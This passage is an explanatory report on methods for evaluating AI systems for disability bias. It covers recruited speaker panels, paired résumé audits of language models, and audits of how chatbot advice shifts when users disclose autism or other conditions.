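An evaluator can also test many commands per person. How much this helps depends on how similar each person's results are. If the correlation between two results from the same person is 0.3, an invented figure, then 100 commands each would reduce the requirement from 430 people to

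430 × (1 + 99 × 0.3) / 100 ≈ 132.

Another 1,000 commands each would hardly help, because the number can never fall below 0.3 × 430 = 129. Extra recordings make the evaluator more certain about the people already on the panel but give no information about anyone else. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise counting speakers instead of recordings. In one of their tests, they had 1,058 recordings from only nine speakers with cerebral palsy, and they estimated a character error rate of 8.5%, with a 95% interval from 5.0% to 14.3%.

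### Who joins a panel and who cannot

The sample-size formula assumes that panel members are a random sample of the group, but volunteers rarely are. Raters needed a Prolific account and had to read hostile remarks and fill in an online survey. The disabled participants all lived in the US and reported fluent English, and 134 of the 170 across the study's two stages were white. More than half had a psychological disorder, a category that included attention deficits. The breakdown has no category for intellectual disability, and people with a severe intellectual disability probably could not have done the task without help.

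Panels that ask for disabled volunteers also lose people who do not call themselves disabled, and these people are more often women, Hispanic or employed. Lea and colleagues partly avoided this by asking for people who stutter, so volunteers did not have to call themselves disabled. A speech therapist then listened to each volunteer. For other conditions, the screening survey could avoid the word "disabled" by asking functional questions.

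In India, Phutane and Vashistha used personal contacts, disability organisations and social media to look for people to rate the Hindi comments, but struggled to find a broad sample. Members of disability organisations may have thought more about ableism than non-members, so recruiting through these organisations could affect the ratings.

The Speech Accessibility Project reaches some people whom an online marketplace would miss. It has worked with nearly 15 partner organisations that have direct contact with possible participants (Speech Accessibility Project, 2026), and according to its sign-up page, a mentor guides volunteers through the consent process. This may help explain how it recruited at least 165 people with Down syndrome. But it accepts only adults in the US and Canada, and excludes residents of Illinois, Texas and Washington because of those states' privacy laws. In autumn 2025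 it was still preparing to recruit people who stutter and people who are deaf or hard of hearing.

Participants record themselves at home, so they need a suitable device of their own and enough stamina to speak at length. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) reports that therapists gave most recordings in the 2025 competition the best rating for intelligibility. If people with severe impairments are less likely to volunteer, error rates measured on the panel will be too low.

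Weighting can correct for some of this. Nguyen and colleagues' model had a character error rate of 6.1% on their own panel of 41 people and 7.9% on the competition's hidden test. When they weighted the panel to match the hidden test's mix of conditions, the panel error rate rose to 6.8%, which closed about two-fifths of the gap. They attribute part of the gap to having too few of the hardest-to-understand speakers, and weighting by condition cannot add people who never joined the panel.

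### Pay and burden

Phutane and colleagues paid up to $10 for a 15-minute survey. At $10 each, paying the 3,440 people needed to compare seven conditions with a control group would cost about $34,000 before fees. A large technology company can easily afford that, so the main obstacle to a short survey is finding participants.

Other panels ask for much more. Lea and colleagues asked participants to record 121 commands and up to ten dictated messages. In their related survey of 61 people who stutter, 41 said that speaking took some physical effort and seven said it took a very high effort. A longer test takes more effort for people like them than for fluent speakers, and the most tired may drop out first. Evaluators could reduce this burden by recruiting more people and asking each to record less, since the calculation above suggests that after the first few dozen commands they learn more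 from a new participant than from asking the same person to continue.

Rating abuse can be distressing because the raters have to read insults aimed at people like themselves. Phutane and colleagues let participants skip questions, gave them up to an hour and offered mental health resources. They also worded the questions as if the comments were addressed to someone else. These precautions seem sensible, but people who expect the material to upset them may still decline to take part, and their ratings might have been the highest.

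### Small panels that look for failures

A panel far too small to estimate how common a problem is can still reveal that the problem exists. If a problem affects 10% of users, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one of 20 randomly chosen people will run into it. If it affects 1% of users, the chance is only 18%. An evaluator can improve these odds by choosing people who differ from each other, for example by including both people who block when they stutter and people who repeat syllables.

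The history of the cut-off problem shows how this can work. Before Apple's study, other researchers had interviewed 11 people who stutter and asked them to keep a diary about their smart speakers for three weeks. Participants said that the device stopped listening too soon, that some had trouble with the sounds in the wake phrase, and that they felt under pressure when using it in front of others. There were too few participants to show how common these problems were, but they identified the cut-off failure that Lea and colleagues later measured at 24% of commands.

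Phutane and colleagues also had a panel of 40 disabled people assess the language models' explanations of why comments were ableist. One comment claimed that blind people cannot have migraines triggered by light. Claude's explanation criticized the comment for misunderstanding disability in general but did not mention that many legally blind people have some sight. Panel members found many explanations vague, and some found them condescending. A model's ratings would not reveal these problems, because a model can give a comment the right score for a poor reason. Interviews with autistic people who ask chatbots for advice serve a similar purpose.

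Such panels can also question whether the evaluator is measuring the right thing. When Lea and colleagues asked people who stutter about a future system that would transcribe their speech perfectly, 53 of 61 were at least somewhat interested. Others preferred to type, because speaking would still take effort or they did not want to stutter in public. A voice-only product would be a barrier for them even if it made no transcription errors.

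This is the best argument for participatory evaluation, in which disabled people help decide what a test should measure as well as supplying the data. According to the Speech Accessibility Project's *Frequently asked questions* page, disability organisations help the project identify needs and review the consent process. The usual objection is that a few participants cannot speak for everyone, and the disagreement between US and Indian raters supports it. A company could also pick agreeable participants and present their approval as proof of fairness.

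The objection is serious if a small panel decides whether a system is fair, but much weaker if the panel suggests what to test. Trewin thought it impractical to test every subgroup of disabled people, so an evaluator with a limited budget has to choose which ones to test. If three people on a panel of 20 say that an assistant cuts them off, the evaluator has a reason to recruit more people who block when they speak and count how often the assistant interrupts them.

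## Invented job applicants: résumé tests of language models

Panels of real people are slow and expensive to run, while invented job applicants cost almost nothing. The evaluator also decides what each résumé contains. In a paired résumé test, a system compares two applications that differ only in one signal of disability, such as an award for deaf students, so a consistent preference for one version must come from that signal.

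Researchers first used the method on human employers. According to *Disability discrimination in hiring* (Schwitter, Chatzitheochari and Liebe, 2025), the first such test on disability took place in 1973, when a young man interviewed for jobs at 32 factories in Connecticut. He told half of them that he had spent the past nine months travelling, and the other half that he had been in a mental hospital for that time. He got four job offers as a traveller and two as a former patient, too few offers to rule out chance.

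Later experiments mostly used written applications, which are easier to keep identical. In the largest, *The Disability Employment Puzzle* (2015), Ameri, Schur and colleagues answered 6,016 advertisements for US accounting jobs, sending one application to each employer. A third of the cover letters disclosed a spinal cord injury, a third disclosed Asperger's syndrome and a third disclosed neither. Every letter mentioned voluntary work for a disability organisation, so an interest in disability could not explain the result. Employers showed interest in 4.87% of the disabled applicants and 6.58% of the others, which is the 26% gap Trewin cites. The gap in interview requests alone was 11% and could be due to chance.

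The US gap was wider for experienced applicants (34%) than for novices. A British experiment found roughly the opposite. In *Productivity Signals and Disability-Related Hiring Discrimination*, Antinyan, Burn and Jones (2024) applied for about 4,000 accounting jobs and found that wheelchair users got 15% fewer callbacks. The gap was 21% for accounts assistants and zero for certified accountants, according to Cardiff University's *UK study exposes widespread hiring bias against disabled job applicants*.

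These experiments provide little evidence about most conditions. Schwitter and colleagues list 28 audit studies, one of which tested a language model instead of employers. Half of the 28 covered wheelchair users, and none covered ADHD.

### GPT-4 and four extra lines on a CV

Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, ran the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now outdated. They started with an advertisement for a research job at a large software company and the seven-page CV of a co-author, a disabled graduate student in computer science. They made six copies of the CV and added four lines to each: a finalist place for a leadership award, a $2,000 scholarship, a talk on a student panel and membership of a student association. In each copy, all four lines named the same condition, or just "disability".

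GPT-4 compared each copy with the original ten times. Glazko and colleagues then repeated the test with a customised GPT-4 that they had told to avoid ableism and follow the principles of disability justice, a framework developed by disabled activists.

| Condition named in the extra lines | Times GPT-4 ranked the longer CV first, out of 10 | With disability justice instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Disability (unspecified) | 5 | 10 |
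| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 60 | 15 | 37 |

The longer CV had everything the original had plus four achievements, so a fair recruiter should have preferred it every time. GPT-4 did so in a quarter of the trials. The added length alone doesn't explain this, because GPT-4 ranked the longer CV first in 23 of 30 trials when the four achievements named no group, or concerned athletes or people from Seattle. Those trials used a later version of GPT-4, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

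After each ranking, GPT-4 listed the pros and cons of both candidates. It mentioned diversity, equity and inclusion 290 times when discussing the disability CVs and 113 times when discussing the original CV, although only one of the four added lines was about such work. It said the autistic candidate had less leadership experience, even though that CV listed an extra leadership award. It also described some disabled candidates' research as narrow, although both CVs listed the same research. None of its answers mentioned the cost of employing a disabled person, a common worry among human employers. The lists are useful clues, but GPT-4 wrote them after choosing, so they may not give the real reasons for its choices.

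The experiment shows that the four lines caused the lower ranking, but not why. GPT-4 may have penalised either disability or anything that looked like activism. Ameri and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every applicant the same voluntary work. A résumé test could also avoid it by comparing a disabled students' award with an award for advocacy on behalf of disabled students.

The ten trials also repeated the same comparison, so they measure how consistently GPT-4 ranked one CV for one job. They provide no information about other candidates. Even for this CV, five first places out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 19% to 81%.

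The instructions clearly helped some versions of the CV, but not the one that mentioned depression. The test could not show whether the instructions overcorrected, because the disability CV was always the stronger one. Testing for that would require pairs in which the disabled candidate is less qualified. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about such instructions, citing a study in which simple anti-bias prompts stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail about the employer and the job.

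### Newer models and a smaller penalty

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, ran a much larger test on 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They generated 100 candidates for each of 177 occupations and added to each résumé a short block stating the candidate's sex, race and whether they reported a disability. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications. They used a regression to separate the effect of each label from those of education, experience and skills.

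Twenty of the models had been through instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On average, these models chose disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates. In a contest between two equally qualified people, the disabled one would win about 48% of the time. The penalty is about the same as for having half a year less education. It is far smaller than in Glazko's test, but results varied between models, and some favoured disabled candidates. An employer would therefore need to test the model it uses. Newer models have already replaced several of those tested here.

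Wang and colleagues compare the 6% with human employers, who gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses in a large meta-analysis. The smaller figure may not mean that the models discriminate less, because the tasks differed. The employers could reject everybody and often learned of a specific condition from a letter, while the models had to pick one of two people and saw only a general label. The same model might treat "reports a disability" and "has schizophrenia" very differently.

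Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after instruction tuning, and found that tuning made the penalty about two and a half times as large. They suggest that the training data may be part of the reason. In the safety training data for Olmo 3, an open model, examples that advocate equal treatment were 34% less common for disability than for gender and 40% less common than for race.

The size of the increase is somewhat misleading, though, because the models barely responded to anything on the résumé before tuning. Tuning made them respond to everything, and their weight on education grew faster than their weight on disability. Relative to education, the penalty in these pairs fell from the equivalent of 1.6 years of education to 0.9.

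### The penalty for declining to answer

Many employers ask about disability on a form and let applicants decline to answer. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025) tested how five small language models use this information. Kamruzzaman and Kim created three candidates with the same name, sex, race and qualifications. One said they had a disability or used to have one, one said they had never had one, and one wrote "I do not want to answer". The models had to choose one of the three for each of 16 occupations.

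All five models most often chose the candidate who answered that they had no disability. Llama 3.2 and Mistral chose the candidate who declined to answer more often than the one who disclosed a disability, while GPT-4o-mini did the reverse. An applicant who doesn't know which model an employer uses therefore can't know whether declining to answer would be better than disclosing. Mistral's explanation for one of its choices suggested that a man without a disability had built his career without needing accommodations.

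The penalty for declining to answer a disability question matters because so many disabled people decline. Suppose 1,000 disabled people apply for jobs and are asked whether they are disabled. Of these, 200 answer yes, 500 decline to answer and 300 answer no. A model selects for interview 7% of those who answer yes, 8% of those who decline and 10% of those who answer no. Compared with selecting everyone at the 10% rate, the people who answer yes lose 6 interviews and the people who decline lose 10. An evaluator who compared only yes with no would miss 10 of the 16 lost interviews. Non-disabled people who decline to answer for privacy would lose interviews too.

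Kamruzzaman and Kim's design probably exaggerates how strongly a model would respond in practice. The three candidates differed only in their answer about disability, so a model that had to choose had no other basis for choosing. In Wang's test, where qualifications also varied, disability had only a small effect on the average model. Kamruzzaman and Kim's test also doesn't cover résumés that never mention disability, because even the candidate who disclosed nothing had explicitly refused to answer. An employer can prevent this particular penalty by not giving the model the form.

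### Differences between conditions

Wang's label and Kamruzzaman and Kim's form both treat disability as a single category. Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025), in *AccessEval*, compared nine types of disability, using questions to chatbots instead of résumés. They wrote 234 general questions, such as how parents can support their children's education at home, and nine versions of each, one for each type of disability. They put the questions to 21 models. One program measured how positive each answer's tone was, another how favourably it portrayed people, and a language model judged its accuracy and usefulness.

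The table shows how often the answer that mentioned disability scored at least 5% worse than the general one.

| Type of disability | Worse portrayal | Worse tone | Less accurate or useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 56% | 60% | 48% |
| Neurological | 51% | 55% | 43% |
| Hearing | 61% | 67% | 42% |
| Mobility | 63% | 62% | 42% |
| Genetic and developmental | 54% | 51% | 41% |
| Mental health and behavioural | 47% | 44% | 37% |
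| Learning | 59% | 49% | 37% |
| Vision | 61% | 52% | 37% |
| Sensory and cognitive | 52% | 56% | 36% |

These percentages are hard to interpret on their own because random variation alone could make nearly half of the answers worse. The table also leaves out how often the answer about disability was better. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Panda and colleagues did show that answers about visual impairment were worse on average on all three measures.

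The paired questions are not equivalent either. Advice on teaching a blind child is more specialised than advice on teaching children in general, so an answer may be weaker because the question is harder. But some of the errors Panda and colleagues found were clearly failures to understand the condition, such as recommending a screen reader to deaf people or captions to blind people. Differences are easier to interpret in a résumé test, where the qualifications stay the same.

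The ranking of conditions depends on the measure. Answers about hearing had the worst tone, answers about mobility portrayed people least favourably, and answers about speech were least accurate. Answers about mental health had the best tone and portrayed people most favourably. In Glazko's experiment, however, the CV that mentioned depression was among those GPT-4 seldom preferred, and it was the only one that the new instructions did not help. So a model that does well on a condition in one task may do badly on it in another.

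### What a stated label leaves out

A paired test can identify a cause, and it also works for rare conditions. An evaluator who cannot recruit 430 people with cerebral palsy can invent them in an afternoon. These tests can also be large. Keita and colleagues planned nearly 1.5 million requests to five models for their study of sex and race.

That study also shows how easily a test can measure the wrong thing. Keita and colleagues gave each résumé a male or female name, title and pronouns, but also described the men in words like "decisive" and the women in words like "empathetic". The models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for only a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. An evaluator who writes a warmer or more modest résumé for a disabled applicant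 would likewise mix the effect of the wording with the effect of the disability.

Even a harmless addition can lower a candidate's chances. In a résumé experiment in *Thought Branches* (2025), a model judged a candidate for an IT job less favourably after its reasoning mentioned details unrelated to the role, such as speaking Spanish. A résumé test therefore needs a third version with a neutral extra line, like Glazko's award for athletes.

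The more basic limitation is that a model could ignore the word "disabled" and still reject people for indirect signs of disability, such as a gap in employment, unusual phrasing or unexpected behaviour in an interview.

Wang's study comes close to testing one of them, because some of its candidates had no work experience. A disability label lowered the odds of selection by about 7% among candidates with experience and by about 11% among those without. Having no experience lowered the odds far more than the label did, whether or not the candidate had a disability. If disabled people are more likely to have little experience, that could hurt them more than the label does. But the candidates without experience had never worked, which is different from having stopped for a year because of illness.

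Asking a model for its opinion is not a good substitute for a résumé test. In *BiasLab* (2026), ten models, including GPT-5.2, leaned towards the view that people with an employment gap do their jobs as well as people without one. A model can give that answer and still rank a résumé with a gap lower. Indirect signals such as dialect can also affect a model's output. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. The same research found that fairness instructions hid the bias only superficially.

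An evaluator could adapt the 1973 experiment to test employment gaps by making four versions of each résumé: one without a gap and three with a nine-month gap that is either unexplained, attributed to travel or attributed to illness. Comparing the first two would show the effect of an unexplained gap, and comparing the last two would show whether the model rates applicants lower for illness than for travel.

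To turn this into a disparity, the evaluator would also need to know how common gaps are. Suppose a model selects 20% of applicants without a gap and 14% of those with one. If 40% of disabled applicants and 15% of other applicants have a gap, the selection rates are

disabled: 0.60 × 20% + 0.40 × 14% = 17.6%

others: 0.85 × 20% + 0.15 × 14% = 19.1%.

The disparity is 1.5 percentage points. The 20% and the 14% come from the résumé test, but the shares of people with gaps have to come from a survey of real applicants. The calculation also assumes that disabled people's gaps are neither longer nor harder to explain than other people's.

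Phrasing is harder to invent than a résumé gap because, as with Olmsted's essay, it is not clear what to imitate. A recruited panel seems the better choice for testing interview behaviour.

### Who writes the personas

Evaluators often use language models to write test material because it is fast. But the models may give everyone with a condition the same personality, so that the test repeats one stereotype and misses the variety of real people.

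There is some evidence that models write about disabled applicants in this way. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate. They checked the conversations for eight kinds of ableism, including "one-size-fits-all" ableism, which treats everyone with a disability as having the same traits or needs. In one conversation, a manager said that being blind would make the candidate "more cautious and detail-oriented". Of the conversations about disabled candidates, 99.7% contained at least one of the eight kinds, but that figure does not show how common "one-size-fits-all" ableism was.

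The study tested conversations about candidates, not personas, and its prompts emphasized the candidates' identities while giving few other details. A model given a full work history might rely less on stereotypes. But a model that invents traits for a blind candidate in a conversation may well invent them when it writes the candidate's résumé.

Evaluators can reduce the risk by having résumés written without reference to the applicant's condition. In Wang's study, GPT-4o generated the work histories without being given anyone's sex, race or disability, and the researchers added those labels afterwards. This keeps stereotypes about disabled people out of the work histories, but it also gives disabled applicants the same careers as everyone else, with no gaps, changes of occupation after an injury or runs of part-time jobs. The design can therefore measure the effect of a label, but not how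 a system treats disabled people's actual careers.

Another answer is to have members of the group write the personas. Glazko's CV belonged to a disabled researcher who had passed a recruiter's first screening for the same job. The control CV left out the four lines because some of the researchers had themselves been advised to leave such lines off. This makes the comparison realistic, which one based on an invented career might not be.

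But one person's résumé cannot represent a group as varied as disabled people. Glazko and colleagues changed the condition in the four lines and kept everything else, so their deaf, autistic and depressed applicants all had the same education and research career. An evaluator could instead ask thirty people with each condition for their résumés and ask them to mark the lines they would remove to hide it. Each résumé, with and without those lines, would make a realistic pair, and the thirty would differ from each other as real applicants do. The evaluator would have to recruit and pay a small panel, but could then reuse its résumés, with permission, to test every new model.

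## Invented users who disclose autism and ask for advice

A fair résumé screener should give equally qualified candidates the same result. The fairness of advice is harder to judge, because people who tell a chatbot about a disability often want the answer to change. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) measured how six language models change their advice when a user discloses autism, then asked autistic adults what they thought of the changes.

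### Twelve stereotypes as everyday choices

Wohn and colleagues took 12 stereotypes of autistic people from earlier research, including that they are introverted, obsessive, dangerous, honest and creative. They wrote a dilemma for each stereotype, ending in "Should I do A or B?" The better choice could depend on whether the user has the trait. In the dilemma about intelligence, the user can attempt a hard calculus problem or pass it to a coworker.

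The researchers first measured how each trait affected the advice, by having invented users state, for example, that they were introverted or that they were extroverted. They then tested whether "I am autistic" shifted the advice the same way. They measured the traits first because a change in advice when a user mentions autism does not show which stereotype is responsible, or whether any is. Earlier audits of this kind mostly measured a difference between groups and left the researchers to guess the stereotype behind it.

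### One dilemma from start to finish

In the dilemma about introversion, the user's coworkers are going out for drinks. The user is drained after a long day but wants to bond with the team, and asks whether to decline politely or join them.

1. Each of the six models wrote 20 new versions of the dilemma, with other details but the same choice between resting and socialising. The experiment used these 120 versions instead of the original.
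2. Each model advised users who described themselves as introverted and users who described themselves as extroverted. There were five wordings of each trait, such as "shy" or "outgoing", and two runs per wording, so each description produced 1,200 answers per model.
3. Each model then gave 1,200 answers to users who disclosed autism, again in five wordings, and 1,200 to users who said nothing about themselves.
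4. The researchers compared the two shifts.

With 12 stereotypes and six models, this comes to about 345,000 answers. The table shows how often each model recommended declining the invitation.

| Model | Extroverted | No description | Introverted | Autistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5% | 16% | 56% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17% | 34% | 41% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14% | 40% | 74% | 74% |
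| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 37% | 54% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28% | 40% | 50% | 84% |
| Qwen 3 | 28% | 44% | 55% | 75% |

Every model recommended declining more often to introverted users than to extroverted ones, so introversion does affect the advice. But in five of the six models, disclosing autism had a larger effect than disclosing introversion, so an assumption that autistic users are introverted may not fully explain the advice they receive. The models may also associate autism with exhaustion or sensitivity to noise, which are separate reasons to avoid a bar after work.

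On average across the six models, 35% of answers recommended declining without disclosure and 74% did with it. Wohn and colleagues report that disclosure made this advice about 2.4 times as likely. That figure is the average of the six models' ratios, and Claude's nearly fivefold increase raises it. Pooling all the answers gives a ratio of 2.1.

The paper's main measure of a shift is the difference between two rates divided by the larger rate. For Claude this is (74.3 − 15.5) / 74.3 = 0.79. Counting recommendations to join instead would give (84.5 − 25.7) / 84.5 = 0.70 for the same answers. The measure can also make a small change look large, since a rise from 1% to 2% scores 0.5. Differences in percentage points are easier to compare.

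### Four shifts towards caution

Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in about half of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. It had little effect in the dilemmas about intelligence, honesty and meanness. For four stereotypes (introverted, obsessive, aromantic and dangerous), the advice changed significantly in at least five of the six models. The next table shows how many percentage points more often each model recommended the cautious option to autistic users.

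| Model | Decline a social event | Stick with a favourite | Avoid romance | Avoid confrontation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 59 | 31 | 18 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28 | 53 | 6 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34 | 31 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40 | 35 | 16 | −4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45 | 55 | 20 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 | 30 | 38 | 7 | 10 |

The two exceptions, Gemini on romance and GPT-4o mini on confrontation, could be due to chance. Some of the other small shifts are also less certain than they look, because the significance tests treated ten answers to the same version of a dilemma as independent. The shifts of 30 points or more are too large for this to matter.

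The last column does not fit its stereotype well. Llama and DeepSeek were more likely to recommend confrontation to users who called themselves dangerous than to users who called themselves calm, but less likely to recommend it to users who disclosed autism. The two models steered autistic users away from conflict, but the results don't suggest that they treated those users as dangerous. Without the first step, an evaluator could easily have reported that they did.

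Wohn and colleagues also checked whether the versions of a dilemma where the trait changed a model's advice most were also the ones where autism changed it most. The correlation was 0.55 for Claude on social events and 0.60 for Gemini on sticking with a favourite. Averaged over all 12 stereotypes, it ranged from 0.01 for Qwen to 0.33 for DeepSeek. A general tendency to give autistic people cautious advice seems to explain the results better than 12 separate stereotypes do.

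All six models are now out of date, and several were small, cheap versions even when new. The audit could be rerun in days, but no one seems to have published a repeat on current models, so the sizes of these shifts are weak evidence of the advice a user would get today.

### What autistic adults thought of the advice

The researchers showed 11 autistic adults in the US charts of some of the results, along with pairs of full answers written with and without the user disclosing autism. In one example, the AI discouraged the user from asking somebody out. One participant was furious and said such advice "could have really negative effects on the person", while another thought it made some sense. One participant said they would rather have cautious advice in general than be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another objected, "It's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you."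 Some participants found the advice helpful in one situation and patronising in another.

Their judgements also depended on what they saw. One participant assumed from a chart that the model was being condescending, then changed their mind after reading its explanation, which was about the user's comfort. As in Glazko's résumé test, the models produced these explanations after making their decisions, so the explanations may not give the real reasons. An ordinary user would see the explanation but not the chart.

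Most of the 11 participants, including some of the harshest critics, said they would still disclose autism when asking for personal advice. One suggested describing relevant traits instead of naming the condition, and another suggested asking every question twice, with and without the disclosure. The researchers picked the examples, and two participants never use chatbots, so the interviews show that autistic people disagree but not how common each view is.

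### Why equal output is a poor standard

If a test required the same output with and without disclosure, all six models would fail it on after-work drinks, and a model that ignored everything users said about their disabilities would pass. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults who use or have used chatbots, and five described an assistant ignoring a physical limitation they had told it about. One, who has muscular dystrophy and uses a power wheelchair, told an assistant they felt unwell, and it suggested they get up and take a walk. The assistant might have given a non-disabled user the same answer, when it should have taken this user's disability into account.

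Giving everyone the same design can also disadvantage people who disclose nothing. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), a review of research on autism and AI, cites studies in which autistic people preferred chatbots that seem less human, while other users may prefer human-like ones.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness sometimes requires distinguishing between groups. For instance, a model's answers should reflect that the US military draft applies only to men. They wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models make such distinctions, and found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at it. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models can often identify the relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is a simpler rule. Models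 did better on four benchmarks when they had to identify the differences before deciding.

The question about the draft has a correct answer, but whether an autistic person should go for drinks depends on the person. Suppose 200 autistic users ask, and half would be better off declining and half would be better off joining. A model that can't distinguish the two groups recommends declining to 74% of each, so its advice is wrong for 74 people who would be better off joining and 26 who would be better off declining. If a developer lowers the rate to 35%, to match users who disclose nothing, the advice is wrong for 35 people in the first group and 65 in the second. Equalising the rates changes which people get bad advice, but the total is still 100.

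An evaluator therefore needs to know what a change in advice is based on. A change is easy to defend if it follows from a need the user has stated. Most of what Taheri and colleagues' participants told chatbots was of this kind, and they mentioned using a screen reader or a wheelchair more readily than they named a diagnosis. It is hard to defend a change that overrides what the user wants. The audit could test for this by adding a goal, such as "I want to make friends at work", to the prompts with and without disclosure. If disclosing autism still made a model more likely to recommend staying at home, few people would think the model was adapting its advice in a way the user wanted.

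Many cases fall between these two. A noisy bar is a problem for only some autistic people, and a good adviser might ask about it or suggest joining for half an hour. The audit ruled out such answers by making the models choose A or B, a format participants found unrealistic.

One proposed remedy keeps the content of an answer the same for everybody and adapts only its style. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes a system that removes irrelevant details about the user's identity, generates a core answer and then adjusts the presentation. This makes sense for factual questions, but for personal advice somebody still has to decide whether autism is relevant, and the interview participants disagreed about that.

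### Layout and substance in newer models

Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, looked at full answers from two newer models, the chat version of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since superseded. Their benchmark, NDBench, has 24 questions about planning tasks, technical concepts, emotional distress and masking (hiding autistic or similar traits to seem "normal"). They put each question to both models for each of four invented users: one with ADHD, one with autism, one with dyslexia and one with both autism and ADHD.

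Both models answered each question under three conditions. They received no information about the user in the first and a profile of the user in the second. In the third, they received the profile and four instructions: use headings and lists, break tasks into steps, acknowledge the user's experience before giving advice, and do not recommend masking. With four users and 24 questions, this produced 576 answers.

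| | No profile | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in length, in tokens (word pieces) | | +39 | +84 |
| Change in number of headings | | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Change in words per step | | +6 | +13 |
| Encouragement of masking, Claude (0 to 4) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Encouragement of masking, GPT-5 (0 to 4) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Gupta and Buryi conclude that the adaptation is structural rather than cosmetic, but headings and longer steps are mostly layout, and the profile alone barely changed how much the models encouraged masking. The profile also stated which format, level of detail and tone the user preferred. The models may have just followed those preferences, and their answers might have changed much less if they had been told only that the user was autistic.

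The drop in the third condition mainly shows that the models followed an instruction not to recommend masking. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives final scores of 0.29 and 0.40 instead of 0.31 and 0.50.

It is also unclear whether users would want the change. In one question, a boss keeps telling the user to "read the room", and the user asks how to force themselves to act more normal. Without a profile, both models gave practical tips. With the profile and instructions, both advised against trying to act normal and offered ways to work out what the boss meant. Many autistic people would welcome that, since masking can harm mental health, but somebody afraid of losing their job might prefer the tips.

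No neurodivergent people rated the answers. Two language models scored them, and their scores largely matched on masking but did not match reliably on whether an answer was infantilising or relied on stereotypes. Infantilisation and stereotyping were among the main complaints in Wohn and colleagues' interviews. Gupta and Buryi take the low scores on both as a sign that such answers are uncommon. But a kindly worded answer that tells an autistic person to stay at home could score low on both and still be patronising.

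Tone is also hard to interpret. Panda and colleagues counted a less positive answer as a sign of bias. Gupta and Buryi scored tone with the same program and also found less positive answers, but described them as less effusive. The interviews support both readings. One participant dismissed the default answers as "fluffy", while another found the answers to autistic users "less upbeat" and more pathologising.

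### Users who disclose nothing

Some people have no reason to mention a disability to a chatbot. One participant in Taheri and colleagues' study is hard of hearing but had never told a chatbot, because typing already worked well. Others reveal a disability without meaning to. Another participant, who uses ChatGPT to process transcripts for the media they make about blindness, believed it had inferred that they were blind.

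Chatbots that remember earlier conversations make this more likely. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and it had stored health information about 35% of the users. A question about medication could therefore affect advice on an unrelated subject months later.

There is good evidence that indirect cues change a model's answers, though not yet for disability. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose sex, ethnicity and age were recorded. They placed each conversation before the same set of new questions whose answers should not have depended on who was asking, such as whether a symptom needs medical attention or what salary to expect.

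Llama 3 gave Black and white users significantly different answers to nearly half of the medical questions, and was more likely to advise Black users to seek care. Both Llama 3 and Qwen 3 were sensitive to sex and ethnicity in all five subjects tested. With so many conversations, even a very small difference can be statistically significant, so these results show that the effect is widespread but not that it is large. For the medical and legal subjects, the researchers chose the questions on which each model was least certain, where a slight cue is most likely to change the answer. The earlier conversations differed in topic as well as style, so the "way you talk" includes the choice of topic.

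In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) gave models invented conversations containing stereotypical cues. The models inferred the user's demographic group from these cues, and for some groups the inference persisted even after the user said they belonged to a different group. If disability works the same way, correcting a chatbot's wrong guess may not be enough to change its advice.

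*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a design that an evaluator could adapt. Its matched conversations were generated to differ only in cues such as hobbies and food, but they covered only race, gender and age. Models can probably detect some disabilities as well. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which models inferred depression, stress or suicidal thoughts from text. No one has yet tested whether such inferences change the advice people get.

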